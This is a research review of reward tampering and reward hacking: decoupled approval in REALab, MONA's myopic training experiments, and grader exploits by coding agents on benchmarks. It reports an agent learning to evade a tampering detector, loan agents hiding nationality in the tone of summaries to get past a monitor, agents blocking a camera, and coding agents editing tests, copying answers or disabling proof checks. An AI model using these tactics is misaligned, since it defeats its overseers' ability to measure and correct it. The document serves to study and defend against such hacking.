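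The probability of tampering must stay below a threshold equal to the true gap in approval divided by the bonus, so training would favor pressing a button that added 1,000 at any probability above 0.001. A large bonus also makes each coincidence more dangerous, since a single huge score could push the policy past the threshold. Checks that make tampering difficult early in training would help keep the starting probability low. An agent that already treats tampering as an obvious option may start above the threshold.

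Some other departures from the assumption matter less. If the original button raised all scores but the display could not go above 10, queries about the task would average 5.5 and queries about pressing the button would average 5. The gap would shrink by half, but the task would still score higher on average.

### The REALab experiments

To test whether this matters for neural networks, Uesato and colleagues used REALab, the simulated 3D environment that stores feedback as the distance between two movable blocks. In a task called Unlock Door, the agent controls an avatar with a first-person view and collects apples. Small apples in a large room are worth 1 each. A large apple worth 10 lies behind a door, which opens when the avatar stands on a sensor. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

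The approval scores came from a separate network that Uesato and colleagues had trained on the same task with secure feedback, without trying to make it penalize tampering. They counted an episode as tampering if the true and displayed feedback ever differed by more than 10. Return means the value of the apples the agent actually collected.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
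| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

The standard agent went straight for the blocks and carried them around, ignoring the apples. The agent with secure feedback had nothing to gain from the blocks but still disturbed them in 6% of episodes, so 6% is a better benchmark than zero. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge having no principled way to tell active tampering from a failure to leave the feedback mechanism undisturbed, so they recommend comparing each agent with a baseline.

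Most of the improvement over the standard agent came from myopic approval. Ordinary approval learners gathered apples as intended and did not cross the room to reach a block, but when the route to an apple brought them next to a block, they picked it up or threw it. Decoupling removed most of this behavior. For policy gradients, the tampering rate fell to the benchmark, although the return hardly changed. Q-learning improved on both measures but did not reach the benchmark, and without the step-size correction it tampered in 19% of episodes.

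If opportunities to tamper are far from anything the task requires, myopic approval may be enough without decoupling. But Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to choose among larger actions, such as instructions to a lower-level controller, because people can judge those more easily than individual movements. One such instruction could set off a long sequence that ends in tampering, which would give a myopic learner a reason to choose it and make decoupling matter more.

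In another task, Seek-Avoid, decoupling made no clear difference. The agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and this time the network that supplied approval had learned to avoid tampering. Every approval learner, decoupled or not, tampered in at most 3% of episodes, compared with 68% for the standard agent. When Uesato and colleagues used an approver that was indifferent to tampering, its own policy often disturbed the blocks, and so did agents trained on its scores. Decoupling removes the reward for corrupting feedback, but it doesn't discourage corruption caused by the behavior the evaluator prefers.

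### An agent that learned to get past a detector

A more obvious defense is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network on labeled examples of tampering and normal behavior. They then penalized the standard agent in proportion to the predicted probability of tampering, and ended the episode whenever that probability exceeded one half.

The detector caught every episode with tampering when tested on a standard agent it had not encountered before. It also reduced tampering by an agent with secure feedback from 6% to 2%. But an agent that trained against it with corruptible feedback eventually found a more gradual way of moving the blocks, which the detector did not recognize. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes and went undetected in 46%. Its average return was 1.2, hardly better than with no detector.

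The detector had been accurate on agents that had no reason to evade it. Once its output became part of the reward, agents could gain reward by finding tampering it missed. Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with a method such as decoupled approval, so that tampering the detector misses at least brings no reward. A developer can also keep the detector for deciding whether to release a system. But if the agent was trained against the same detector, a fall in detected tampering may only mean that the agent has learned to evade it.

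### What the evaluator has to know

The experiments tested whether agents would corrupt good approval scores, but not whether people could provide such scores. The simulated approver had learned from the true rewards and could already do the task. Human evaluators may misjudge which action is best, and decoupled approval would then teach the agent their mistake.

Decoupling keeps the agent's action from favoring one answer over another, but it also makes the evaluator's job harder. If the avatar turns left and the query is about turning right, the evaluator must imagine where turning right would have led. They never see the result, which would be the most natural evidence of whether their answer was right, so they can't easily discover a mistake.

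The simulated scores also had a subtler flaw, because they measured how good each action would be if the agent acted perfectly afterwards. A shortcut along a cliff, for example, may be best for a perfect walker but terrible for a clumsy one. Uesato and colleagues concede that approval should ideally reflect how the agent currently behaves, which would require evaluators to keep revising their ratings as it learns.

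The approval agents also used a lot of feedback. They trained for about 100 million steps, with a query at each one. A person answering one query per second without a break would need more than three years. Uesato and colleagues point to other approval-based methods that learned simple video games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback, partly by learning from unlabeled experience as well. But those methods did not decouple the query from the action, and the noise from large offsets would increase the amount of data needed.

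The results in the table are averages over two training runs per agent, except for the standard agent, for which the paper mentions three. Tampering rates differed by less than 3% between runs, but by 20% for the standard agent. The gap between ordinary and decoupled approval is larger than that variation, but two runs are too few to show much about rare failures. The proofs assume neutral corruption, and Uesato and colleagues doubt that REALab satisfies this assumption. They suggest that decoupling may have worked there because self-aggrandizing actions were rare enough. Neither the experiments nor the proofs establish what a trained agent will do in situations unlike those it trained on.

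### Later tests of the idea

Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simpler separation. They trained two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, to answer a question and then grade their own answer. In one condition, the grade was the reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but the reward depended only on an external measure of accuracy. Unlike the 2020 algorithm, this setup did not draw a separate query.

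The difference was largest when the models summarized news articles. When the grade set the reward, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. With external rewards and no self-grading, its accuracy was about 0.20. The average gap between grade and accuracy was about 0.92 when the grade set the reward and about 0.55 when it did not. On arithmetic and on judging whether film reviews were positive, the gap disappeared or became negative when the grade no longer set the reward.

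The algebra that cancels the offset also helps explain the remaining gap of 0.55. If the reward doesn't depend on the grade, training on average pushes the grade neither up nor down, so it doesn't directly correct a model that starts out overrating its summaries. Part of the gap may come from how Africa and Ting measured accuracy. They used the overlap in wording with a reference summary, and even good summaries score well below 1 on that measure. They warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades without being rewarded for it, if it realized that the grades could influence whether its developers deploy it.

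*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) also trains agents myopically on approval. It describes decoupled approval as having a similar aim but stronger assumptions and "more conceptual implementations". One of its experiments used a scheme that the paper considers conceptually related to decoupled approval. A frozen model continued from the agent's action to the end of the task, and the result served as the approval for that action. The agent could not coordinate with its own later choices, but it learned to steer the frozen model instead, and the reward hacking returned. In the algorithm from Uesato and colleagues, the evaluator rates the query without anyone carrying it out, so the rated action has no result that could influence its score unless the agent happens to take it as well.

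## MONA: judging a step before its outcome exists

An evaluator can also rate the action the agent actually takes, as long as the rating doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method based on this idea, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), in January 2025. The evaluator rates each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task, so the step's later effects can't raise its score. MONA's separation therefore comes from the timing of the rating rather than from independent draws, as in decoupled approval.

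### What each method reinforces

In a plan with two steps, the agent receives a reward *r*₁ after the first step and *r*₂ after the second. Ordinary reinforcement learning strengthens each step according to all the reward that follows it. MONA strengthens each step according to its own reward plus an approval score, *A*₁ or *A*₂, based on how much the overseer expects the step to help later.

| Method | What reinforces the first step | What reinforces the second step |
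|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | *r*₁ + *r*₂ | *r*₂ |
| MONA | *r*₁ + *A*₁ | *r*₂ + *A*₂ |

The overseer may give a high *A*₁ because they expect *r*₂ to be high, but the actual *r*₂ never enters the sum. An agent can therefore learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer foresees.

This matters for reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designer would not want, by tampering or gaming. MONA targets only multi-step hacks, which Farquhar and colleagues define as hacks in which at least two steps were necessary together but not sufficient alone. Such hacks are hard to catch because an early step can make later evaluations unreliable or lead to situations that no person has seen before.

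A theorem in the paper makes the claim precise with a causal diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it affects. An agent has an incentive to control a variable if a path of arrows leads from its decision through that variable to something that counts toward its score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, such paths run through every later state and reward, but in MONA they run only through the state the action directly produces and that step's reward and approval. A MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later hack, though it still has an incentive to make the present step look good.

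### Writing the tests and then the code

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments. In the main comparisons, both methods received the same feedback and differed only in whether later rewards counted toward earlier steps.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of these tests that it passed. The undesired strategy was to write correct but trivial tests and then write code that did little more than pass them.

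The reward for the tests had one-tenth the weight of the reward for the code. Suppose thorough and trivial tests are equally correct, so either kind earns 0.1, and the code passes 60% of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning then rewards writing thorough tests with 0.7 and writing trivial ones with 1.1. MONA rewards both with 0.1, so the agent has no reason to switch to trivial tests, even though the grader can't distinguish the two kinds.

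The experiment showed the same pattern. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent's tests for a sorting problem consisted of one already sorted list, repeated ten times, and its code returned the list unchanged. Later the agent learned to write code that returned a constant. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs per method, MONA agents earned less of the reward used in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither agent had written. Both kinds of agent tried writing trivial tests during training, but only the ordinary agents learned the strategy.

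The setup was artificial in that the prompt told the model it was a bad programmer. Otherwise, the model already solved such problems too well for training to improve it. Without that prompt, ordinary training still led to the hack, but MONA taught the model nothing new.

### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

The second environment tested whether an agent would hide information from a monitor. The agent first summarized a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that relied on cash flow alone could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

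Ordinary agents scored nearly perfectly, although the monitor almost never penalized them. They had hidden the nationality in the tone of the summary, a form of steganography (concealing a message in innocent-looking text). For a Welsh applicant whose income barely exceeded her expenses, an agent praised a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed only her nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left "very little disposable income". Switching nationalities greatly reduced the ordinary agents' scores but did not affect the MONA agents, which scored about 0.4 and triggered the monitor just as rarely. Each method had five runs.

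The monitor probably did not teach the agents to hide. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, which rewarded mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agent still put it into the tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. In *Optimization around Control*, a talk about these results, Farquhar warns that models can learn to hide their reasoning when developers reward both success at a task and avoidance of some behavior. The accidental run suggests that an existing habit of avoidance can be enough to make a model hide its reasoning.

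The hidden code also changed during training. The researchers measured this by having an untrained copy of the model make decisions from the agents' summaries. Early on, the copy did nearly as well as the ordinary agent, so the agent was exploiting how any such model reacts to a gloomy summary. Later, the agent outperformed the copy by a growing margin because its second step had learned to interpret what its first step wrote.

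### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox, the third environment, is a four-by-four grid based on a 2015 example by Stuart Armstrong. The agent should push one of two boxes into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 for each box in the hole and loses 0.01 for each move, and the episode ends when a camera detects a box going in. But the agent can first push a box in front of the camera to block its view, then get both boxes into the hole. If the intended plan takes 6 moves and this hack takes 20, the agent gets 0.94 for the intended plan and 1.80 for the hack.

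Farquhar and colleagues computed the approval from a policy that performs the task as intended, which in effect assumes a very good overseer. With this approval, the MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone. They then varied the optimization horizon, the number of future steps whose rewards count toward an action. MONA has a horizon of one step, but agents with long enough horizons learned to block the camera.

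Random noise in the approval, which simulated a less reliable overseer, made the one-step agent worse at the task. A somewhat longer horizon restored performance, and even with a lot of noise there was a horizon at which the agent did well without hacking. A developer would struggle to find that horizon because it depends on how many steps the hack takes. Longer horizons stayed safe when blocking the camera required more boxes.

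In another run, the agent always blocked the camera at the start of training. MONA replaced this behavior with the intended one, so it can work even when the agent has already found the hack.

Another environment, in which two agents bid in a series of auctions, gave no useful comparison. Farquhar and colleagues expected ordinary training to produce collusion, and the agents tried it, for instance by hiding their price limits in their opening bids, but they always went back to honest bidding, as they did under MONA.

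### Replacing the perfect overseer

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already had the right answer. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) asked what happens when a trained model gives the approval instead.

Heath first checked the original contrast using the data that the DeepMind team had released. The ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of episodes and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent never hacked and behaved as intended in 99.9%. These figures confirm the paper's results but are not an independent replication, because Heath did not retrain the neural networks at full length. Heath did rerun the simpler version of the experiment, which calculates the best action for every state directly.

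For the learned approval, Heath trained two simple classifiers on sampled moments from the game. One estimated the probability of intended behavior, given the time, the position and the action, and the other estimated the probability of hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

The best agent with learned approval never hacked, but it behaved as intended in only 11.9% of episodes and failed in nearly all the rest. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had a single run. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. More training might have made it competent or might have led it to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

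The second classifier also needed examples that someone had labeled as hacking. Building the approval this way gives up part of MONA's main advantage, which is that the overseer doesn't need to recognize a hack.

### From prediction to outcome

How much protection MONA offers depends on how the overseer arrives at the approval. Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways of doing this, roughly from safest to least safe. The right-hand column gives the main weakness each one adds.

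| How the overseer rates a step | What the agent could exploit |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The overseer's mistakes about this step |
| Predicts how useful the step is if the agent continues | The overseer's mistakes about what the agent will do |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | Effects that the predictor foresees but the overseer does not understand |
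| Finishes the task themselves and rates the result | Its ability to nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and rates the result | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real and rates the result | Any hack that ordinary reinforcement learning would find |

The main experiments with language models used the second method. It is less restrictive than the first because people can often recognize a good plan they could not have carried out.

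If an overseer relies on a prediction market, outcomes can influence its judgment again through the forecast. In the loan task, traders might notice the signal hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high reward. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it was valuable. The agent in the loan task learned to steer a frozen model with the same changes of tone. That model belongs further down the table, with the overseers who finish the task themselves.

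Outcomes can also enter through the data used to train an approval model. Heath's classifiers do not receive the current action's outcome as input, but they were trained on the outcomes of earlier actions. If the labels had counted undetected hacks as successes, the classifiers would have approved of the steps leading up to a hack. Farquhar and colleagues therefore rule out step scores reconstructed from outcomes. Nobody has yet measured how safety and performance change across the whole range of approval methods, and Heath's pilot did not cover those in which someone finishes the task and rates the result.

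### Overseers who wait for the result

The overseer has to rate each step before its outcome exists, even though the step's value is much easier to judge afterwards. Suppose an agent spends nine steps assembling a misleading report and presents it in the tenth. An overseer who rates each step as it happens gives the first nine no credit for the success of the presentation. If the overseer waits to read the finished report, is impressed, and approves all ten steps, training reinforces the entire deception. The training is still technically myopic, because the agent learns each step only from that step's own score. But the overseer has credited the earlier steps with the final success, just as ordinary reinforcement learning would have done.

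This conflicts with a remedy for single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The proposal is to show raters the simulated consequences of a reply, so that they stop rewarding advice that sounds good but turns out badly. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep consequences out of the ratings and deal with sycophancy by other means, because including them would bring back the incentive for multi-step hacks.

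They do allow a small exception. In the discussion below their blog post, one of them recommended showing the overseer of a computer-using agent the screen that immediately follows each action. An agent booking a restaurant table might click on the menu by mistake, and an overseer who saw the result would be less likely to approve the click. The exception is safe only if the agent cannot fake the next screen with a single action, since it could otherwise earn approval that way.

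### What a single step can still do

MONA does not reduce the incentive to deceive the overseer within a step. In the programming task, some agents wrote a long list of special cases that returned the expected answer to each test. The researchers had penalized long programs, so the agents did not benefit from this, but MONA itself did nothing to discourage it. Letting the agent explain its action helps the overseer rate it but also gives the agent more opportunity to mislead the overseer.

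The size of a step therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough that the overseer can evaluate it accurately and the agent can't do unacceptable damage within it. For a very capable agent, this may severely limit the size of a step.

Myopic training can also produce an agent that thinks more than one step ahead. If the overseer approves chess moves based on where they lead, the agent has to work out where they lead too. Richard Ngo, who questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, warned that an agent might learn to optimize on its own while it runs. Such an agent might have goals that differ from its reward, and might take a step now that commits it to pursuing them later. Farquhar and colleagues consider this a reasonable concern. MONA does not reward such a step, but it does not rule it out.

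The MONA paper also could not prove that a shorter horizon always means less hacking. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good by itself, and then be close enough to the reward to learn the rest. The paper considers such accidents much less dangerous than a search for hacks.

A deeper disagreement is over whether approval is any safer than reward when both come from the same person. One argument that it is safer is that an overseer who sees an agent begin something drastic can refuse to approve that step, even if it would lead to an excellent score, so a small error in the approval is unlikely to encourage a catastrophe. The opposing argument is that an overseer who wants a capable agent must approve steps that lead to valuable positions, and gaining money, access or influence often does. If the overseer can rate a step only by imagining its outcome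 and scoring that, their approval has the same faults as the reward they have in mind. The answer depends on whether people can judge steps in some other way, such as by whether the reasoning is sound, and on whether the overseer understands the task at least as well as the agent does.

### The price of limited foresight

MONA agents can do better than their overseers. If the approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after each step, the agent does at least as well as the expert from every state, because it always chooses the best action available before the handover. If the approval reflects an optimal policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. Both proofs assume that the approval is exact and measure success by a reward function that may be wrong.

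MONA's drawback is that it rules out any strategy whose value the overseer can't foresee. On move 37 of its second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, the Go program AlphaGo made a play that top players first took for a blunder and later judged brilliant. An overseer rating moves in advance would probably have given it a low rating.

Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a surprising move that wins is a good move. When the reward only approximates what people want, a surprising strategy with a high score may be a discovery or a hack, and people may be unable to tell which. MONA agents will usually score lower on the measure used in training, which the researchers consider acceptable when nobody trusts that measure. The programming experiment supports this view, although they concede that the trade-off needs more testing.

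In 2025 MONA's researchers advised against using it for the systems of the day. When a reader asked why companies had not already adopted it, one of the researchers replied that there was little serious reward hacking yet. But MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that modern agents now often cheat, for example by hard-coding answers to the tests that check their work. This strengthens the case for some defense, but not always for MONA, since an agent can often hard-code an answer in a single step.

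### Language-model agents since 2025

Training a chatbot on human ratings of single replies already resembles MONA, because the reward for each reply depends only on that reply's rating. Applying MONA to agents that work through long tasks is harder. In the discussion of their post, Farquhar and colleagues suggested that a person or a language model might rate a computer-using agent in steps of around a hundred clicks. They also wrote that the core team had moved on to other work and that they hoped others would continue the research.

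Developers of such agents have mostly relied on outcomes instead. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes many methods that reward an agent for the result of a whole task. One reward at the end gives little information about which steps helped, so newer methods use the final results to score each step.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025), for example, introduces iStar, which ranks complete attempts at a task by their outcomes and trains a model on pairs of better and worse attempts to score individual steps. The agent then learns from both the step scores and the final outcome. A step that contributes to an undetected hack can score highly, because the hack made the whole attempt look successful. iStar was designed to assign credit efficiently, and although its step scores resemble approval, it does not provide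 MONA's separation.

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) notes that models trained to maximize the reward for their next reply do so at the expense of the conversation as a whole. Under MONA, the overseer would address this by rating how well each reply serves the rest of the conversation. The paper instead trained a model on whole conversations with a simulated user, and the reward hacking continued. Scores from the reward model, which stood in for human raters, kept rising while performance on a separate evaluation rose and then fell. Some of the model's tricks also appeared in single-reply training, such as asking several questions at once or offering the user a list of options. Shortening the horizon, as MONA does, would not remove those tricks, because each one raises the reward within a single reply.

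## Automated graders for coding agents

When an agent writes software, the evaluator is usually a program called a grader, which runs tests on the work and returns a score. Developers use these scores to compare models and to reward them in training. The agent and the grader often run on the same machine and share files, so separating them is largely a software engineering problem.

### From the workspace to the score

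*BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) divides the scoring of an agent's work into six stages. The work might be repairing a program that adds up invoices.

1. Setup: the system creates a workspace with the broken program and the instructions.
2. Agent phase: the agent reads files, runs commands and edits the program.
3. Handoff: the system passes the finished files to the grader.
4. Outcome computation: the grader runs the program on invoices the agent has not seen and checks the totals.
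5. Reward collection: the system reads the grader's result and records a score.
6. Release: the system publishes logs and scores, and may give the agent feedback before another attempt.

The agent's workspace can improperly affect the score at every stage. Zheng and colleagues set out seven conditions that a trustworthy score must meet.

| Condition | Stage | How a run can violate it |
|---|---|---|
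| Hidden information stays hidden | Setup, agent phase | The correct totals are in a folder the agent can read |
| The agent cannot change what belongs to the grader | Agent phase | The agent edits a test, or a software library that the tests load |
| Only declared files reach the grader | Handoff | An extra file travels with the program and changes how the tests run |
| The score comes from the grader | Reward collection | The system reads the score from a file the agent can write |
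| Failures count as failures | Outcome computation, reward collection | The tests crash and the system records a pass |
| Nothing leaks between runs | Release, setup | Logs from one attempt reveal the answers to the next |
| A pass means what the task intended | Outcome computation | The test invoices are so simple that the broken program passes |

A system can check most of these conditions from its own records of who read, changed or ran what. The exception is whether a passing grade means the agent did what the task intended, which takes judgment.

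Some of these violations are tampering and others are gaming, and a single exploit may combine several. In the runs Zheng and colleagues studied, finding hidden information was the first step in 69 exploits and the last step in only 4. Having the score come from a false source, or having a failure count as a pass, was the first step in 5 and the last in 77. Typically, the agent first gained control of something that belonged to the grader and then used it to produce a false result.

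### Reward hacking in recorded runs

The BenchShield system looks for such routes before a run and records whether an agent used them. To test it, Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs from more than 31,000 public ones, and three people reviewed each. The reviewers found reward hacking in 314 runs (69%).

The researchers selected the runs and included exploits that people had deliberately elicited, so the share is not a base rate. Two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) supplied about 31,500 runs to the pool but 73 to the final collection. The other 383 came from public checks by the maintainers of a third benchmark, Terminal-Bench 3, which tests agents at the command line.

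Rates in ordinary use appear to be much lower. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them and severe evasion of monitoring also in about 2%. These behaviors only partly overlap with reward hacking, but the comparison shows that rates in a selected collection can differ greatly from those in everyday work.

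The collection is more useful for showing how hacking happens. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run, and the median first success at 76%. Agents usually did legitimate work first, so checking only the starting workspace and the final answer would miss what happened in between.

Opportunities to cheat are also common. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, audited 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks. Leading models could pass 323 of them (16%) without doing the work, even with only the task description to go on.

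### What isolation prevents

Zheng and colleagues examined 419 recorded exploits across 178 tasks to determine which ones each of six common isolation measures, used alone, would have made impossible. They counted a task as protected on a condition only if the measure would have stopped every recorded exploit that violated that condition in that task.

| Isolation measure | Share of affected tasks it protects |
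|---|---|
| Run the grader in a separate environment that receives only declared files | 82–95% for each of four conditions: hidden information, control of the grader's files, handoff and source of the score |
| Hide the grader's files until grading starts | Most of what a separate environment achieves for hidden information |
| Make the task files read-only | A third for control of the grader's files |
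| Run the agent without administrator rights | About half for hidden information and for control of the grader's files |
| Restrict the agent's requests to the operating system | 2% |
| Block network access | 2% |

A separate environment was also the only measure that protected any tasks against leaks between runs. Read-only files made some handoff and score-source exploits harder but left other ways to carry them out. A fresh environment for each attempt and limits on computing resources would have prevented nothing.

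None of the measures helped when the system counted failures as passes or when the tests did not measure the intended task, because isolation restricts access to the grader but does not correct how it interprets results.

The analysis probably overstates the protection, because Zheng and colleagues traced past exploits rather than rerunning the agents under each measure. An agent blocked from one exploit may look for another. In one recorded run, an agent could not write to the protected folder for finished answers, so it placed its answer there through the software that manages the sandbox, the closed environment where agents work. The grader rejected the answer and gave it a score of zero. But no file in the task mentions that software, so the task's designers could not have found the weakness by checking those files.

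A fairly simple grading rule can keep failures from being counted as passes. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents keep building on their own code, a step scores zero if the program does not build, if fewer tests run than the grader expects, or if grading takes too long. Before computing the score, the grader also rebuilds each program from source and stops any processes the agent left running.

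### What a passing result can mean

Better rules and stronger isolation between agent and grader do not establish what a passing grade shows. Zheng and colleagues describe two agents that received full marks from graders in separate environments.

One agent had to prove a theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. As designed, the grader applied the agent's changes to a clean copy of the project, rebuilt it and checked the result. But the changes included a setting that switched off a check on which the grader's verdict depended. The agent did this without touching the grader, because the setting was part of the submission that the grader was supposed to receive.

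The other agent had to group messy billing records by customer. It found the answer labels in a public copy of the task and submitted groupings based on them. The answer was correct, and the file had the right name, location and format. Another agent solved the task honestly from the billing records and got the same score.

Cutting off the network would probably have stopped that download, but it would not have helped the grader distinguish the two solutions. If two agents submit identical files, one copied and one worked out, a grader that checks only the file must give them the same score. The copied file contains good answers but is very poor evidence that the agent can match billing records. For a user who needs only the groupings, copying might be acceptable. The meaning of a pass depends on what the developer wants to learn from it, which isolating the agent does not determine.

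A grader can also pass work that doesn't meet the requirements even when the agent hasn't cheated. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that wrote all seven requested tests but put them in a new file instead of the existing one the requirements named. The grader was too weak and passed the work anyway, but there was too little evidence to call the agent's behavior reward hacking.

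Designers can narrow the gap with tests that a shortcut would fail. In a *Multi-step SWE* task, agents build an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Some of the test programs are supposed to stop with an error, so an interpreter that runs every program to the end cannot pass.

Another approach is to examine how the agent reached its answer. When Zheng and colleagues gave a language model only the task, the agent's transcript and the score, it correctly judged whether the agent had reward hacked in 36% of cases, worse than a coin toss. It missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs as hacks.

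BenchShield adds records from the surrounding system, such as what entered the grader and where the score came from. It also sends selected evidence to several language models, each of which answers one narrow question. In a test of 144 runs, it reached a verdict on 126, and 96% of those verdicts were correct. It certified none of the 60 deliberate exploits as clean, but it wrongly flagged 3 honest agents as cheating. The exploits were replays from the researchers' own collection, so the result is weaker evidence of how well BenchShield detects kinds of hacking that nobody has recorded yet.

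Even a detailed record of an agent's actions can miss an exploit that begins after the agent has finished. In a robotics task, an agent submitted a program that, when the grader ran it, altered the grader's model of the robot so that almost any movement looked physically possible. The log of the agent's actions showed only edits to its own file. The models that reviewed the run caught the exploit by reading the file and its edit history, which showed that the agent had corrected the code that altered the robot model. But such reviewers may share the agent's blind spots, and a full check costs $5 to $10 per run.

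### How much hardening helps

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) measured how often agents cheat when an honest solution is available. Thirteen models worked through tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. A grader outside the models' environment recomputed the correct results, and separate rules searched the run logs for exploits, so a run could count as both correct and exploitative.

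OpenAI's o3 had to extract certain identifiers from a large log, but it found a file of precomputed answers next to the task and copied them. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a model. It read the program that checked submissions, found that the program never opened the trained model, and submitted an empty file with invented results.

Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman then tested four protective measures, separately and together.

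| Environment | Average exploit rate |
|---|---|
| No added protection | 6.5% |
| File names or embedded codes that change with each task | 5.2% |
| Checks on intermediate steps | 4.4% |
| Less access to files near the task | 4.1% |
| Grader outside the agent's environment, with strict formats and protected files | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The share of tasks that agents completed correctly barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%, so the agents could succeed about as often without most of the cheating. The separate reductions add up to more than 6.5 percentage points, so the measures overlap, but no single measure came close to the effect of all four combined.

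The fall doesn't show that the agents became more honest, because some of the protections removed files that agents had been copying from. The rates are also lower bounds, since the rules can miss an unfamiliar exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026), which plants its own shortcuts, has a similar limit. Its software watches only those shortcuts, so an agent that cheats in some other way counts as honest.

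All 13 models cheated more on harder tasks, although the available shortcuts stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4.5's cheating rate rose from 0% to 1.8%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rose from 13.9% to 22.3%. A low cheating rate on easy tasks is therefore poor evidence that a model will rarely cheat on harder ones.

Exploit rates rose sharply when agents worked through five steps in sequence. The fifth step is the first that the grader checks against data the agent cannot see. Thaman suggests that agents take more shortcuts once they can no longer check their own work. If so, hidden tests protect the score but may also make agents more likely to try to get around them. The fifth step also comes later and involves different work, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

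### Is the objective at fault, or the model?

If a grader gives a copied answer the same reward as a derived one, a model that learns to copy is doing what it was trained to do. One can therefore argue that "hacking" is the wrong word, and that the fault lies in a badly specified objective rather than in the model. The developers dislike the shortcut, but the reward does not reflect this.

Some of Thaman's results fit this argument. Hardening cut the exploit rate by almost 90% without any change to the models. DeepSeek-V3 cheated in 0.6% of cases. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which has the same architecture and initial training but learned mainly by reinforcement learning, cheated far more often. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that reinforcement learning was responsible. In models whose reasoning was visible, 72% of exploits came with an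 explicit justification, which often presented the shortcut as ordinary efficiency.

But the objective in front of the agent is not the whole explanation, because different models cheat at different rates on the same task. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the AI safety company Gray Swan ran leading models through 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hacked in 0.8% of cases and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The test defined hacking broadly to include crossing boundaries, as when one agent freed up storage by deleting a file that another team was still using.

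Models also try to cheat when cheating cannot succeed. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading models software problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model still searched for the answer, mostly on the hardest problems, and some tried more specialized searches when simpler ones failed. Gui considers this a shortcut that the models learned in training environments where answers did leak. If so, the fault still lies in an objective, but one from earlier training. Fixing an agent's current grader removes the opportunity to cheat but does not stop the agent from trying.

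Models sometimes cheat even when their instructions forbid it. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found that cheating accounted for 37.1% of passes under ordinary instructions. Explicit prohibitions reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Even under the strictest prompt, which said that cheating meant automatic failure, eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. Some prompts made four models cheat more, and agents shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

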